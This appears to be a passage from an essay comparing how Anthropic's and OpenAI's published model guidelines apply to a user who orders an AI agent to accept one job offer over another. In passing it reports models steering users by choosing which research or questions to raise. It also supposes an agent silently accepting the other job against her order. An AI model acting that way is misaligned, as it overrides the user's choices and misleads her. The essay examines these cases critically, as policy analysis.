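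Choosing which questions to ask is also a form of influence. Koralus accepts that the tutor's own view guides its questions, and that a manipulator can look much like a philosopher. He answers that the system must itself be seeking the truth. That is hard to verify in a language model, and Betley and colleagues found that models can favour one side by selecting which research to mention. Asking the woman five questions about evenings and one about money would push her towards job A, even if the adviser recommended nothing. The swapped-jobs test works here too, because a developer can count the questions.

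### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five things Claude should attend to when someone gives it a task. OpenAI relies more on ranking instructions by their source. The table shows the provisions closest to the two-jobs case. Neither company discusses that case, so the last column is inference.

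| Developer | Provision | Applied to the woman's order to accept job B |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Immediate desires: read a request neither too literally nor too liberally | Accept B, and don't treat the order as "accept whichever job my weights favour" |
| Anthropic | Final goals: point out other bugs in a user's code, but don't necessarily fix them | Mention the conflict and leave it for her to resolve |
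| Anthropic | Background desiderata: keep to standards the user wouldn't think to mention | Decline A politely, in case she wants to work there one day |
| Anthropic | Autonomy: voice concerns, but respect the user's wishes on matters within their own life | Accept B even if A looks better |
| Anthropic | Wellbeing: give weight to long-term flourishing without being paternalistic | Raise the effect on her evenings, without a lecture |
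| OpenAI | Chain of command: follow the user unless a higher-ranking instruction conflicts | Accept B, since nothing of higher rank forbids it |
| OpenAI | Help users make their own best decisions, without an agenda and with critical feedback when appropriate | Tell her about the conflict, but don't campaign for A |
| OpenAI | Limit side effects: avoid irreversible actions and bad surprises where possible | Check with her before declining A |

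Both sets of rules therefore favour carrying out her choice and voicing a concern, perhaps checking with her before the letters go out. Neither would let the model accept job A against her order. Doing so silently because it fits her stated values would be the clearest violation, since it would disregard her wishes and give her a very bad surprise.

The companies reach this position for different reasons. Askell and colleagues want Claude to help out of care for people's "deep interests and intentions". They consider a user's reliance on Claude acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection, which is close to serving her reflective preference. They also say Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

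OpenAI is warier of letting a model judge what is good. Its *Model Spec* (2025) begins with broad goals, such as benefiting humanity and empowering users. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue independently. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone. For example, a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write it, and insisting on an ethical justification first would break the rules.

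In that example, an adviser could make two kinds of comment, which users might find equally irritating. Telling the woman that good parents put their children first would impose a standard on her, as the ethical questions about tobacco do, while telling her that job B scores lower on the weights she supplied applies her own standard. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post on the February 2025 revision, leaves some room for the second kind. OpenAI wants its models to try to understand the user's goals and give critical feedback when appropriate, as well as to avoid steering users.

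The same revision contained a guideline, headed "Highlight possible misalignments", that comes close to requiring disclosure. As the blogger thezvi describes it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a model that thinks a conversation may be going against the user's broader, long-term goals should briefly and respectfully point this out, then respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern. This matches the policy of carrying out the choice and voicing a concern, and the requirement to be brief also discourages nagging.

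The disclosure rule is weak, however, because it is a guideline, the easiest kind of rule to override in OpenAI's hierarchy. Context alone can override a guideline, whereas overriding a default such as truthfulness takes an explicit instruction from a user or developer. That makes sense for tone, but a user who sounds hurried and decisive could lose the warning without asking to, just when a hasty choice is most likely. An AI developer that considered disclosure important could make it a default that only an explicit instruction can override.

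The provisions in the table don't settle some conflicts. They work best when the user has given a clear order, and none of them ranks a written preference above a habit. An agent searching for vacancies has her weights and a history of applications that contradict them, but no order to follow one over the other. Anthropic's rule about ambiguity suggests asking her. OpenAI's chain of command ranks instructions from different sources, but her weights and her applications come from the same person. Models already handle such conflicts differently. In Ellis and Huang's tests, Claude followed written instructions over choices more often than GPT-5.4 did.

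Edelman and colleagues think that documents of this kind will always leave such gaps. They class both OpenAI's spec and Anthropic's earlier constitutional method as "values-as-text", meaning principles stated in ordinary language with no structure showing how they relate. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model could "help" by providing them, refusing or explaining the concepts. Adding a principle to fix one case may cause trouble in others. By the same reasoning, "give weight to wellbeing" and "don't be paternalistic" don't specify how large a conflict between a user's values and choices must be before a model points it out, or how many times it may do so.

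OpenAI defends its spec on the grounds that it contains worked examples near the difficult boundaries and lists of considerations for grey areas, as well as principles. The company compares it to a written constitution that needs case law. It also argues that greater intelligence won't remove the need for public rules, because people disagree about what "helpful" means. A few examples would resolve much of the uncertainty about disclosure. One could show a model mentioning a conflict once before an irreversible step, quoting the user's original words, and then doing as she asks.

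Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents intend. OpenAI says its spec is usually up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, and it has released tests for compliance. For the woman, the rules are evidence of what the developers are trying to build, but only weak evidence of what her own assistant will do.

Her assistant may also come from a third company that has built a product on one of these models. Anthropic calls such companies operators and lets them restrict what Claude discusses if there is plausibly a legitimate reason. It gives the example of an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather, in case customers take the answer as a forecast of delays. If a customer brings up the weather, Claude should say that it can't discuss that topic.

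A recruitment site that earns a fee for each job it fills could instruct its assistant not to comment on whether candidates should accept an offer. The site could defend this as a way to avoid liability for career advice, and Claude might well comply. If the woman asked about her offer, she would at least learn that the assistant couldn't discuss it. But disclosure is meant to tell people about conflicts they haven't noticed, and she won't ask about a conflict she doesn't know exists.
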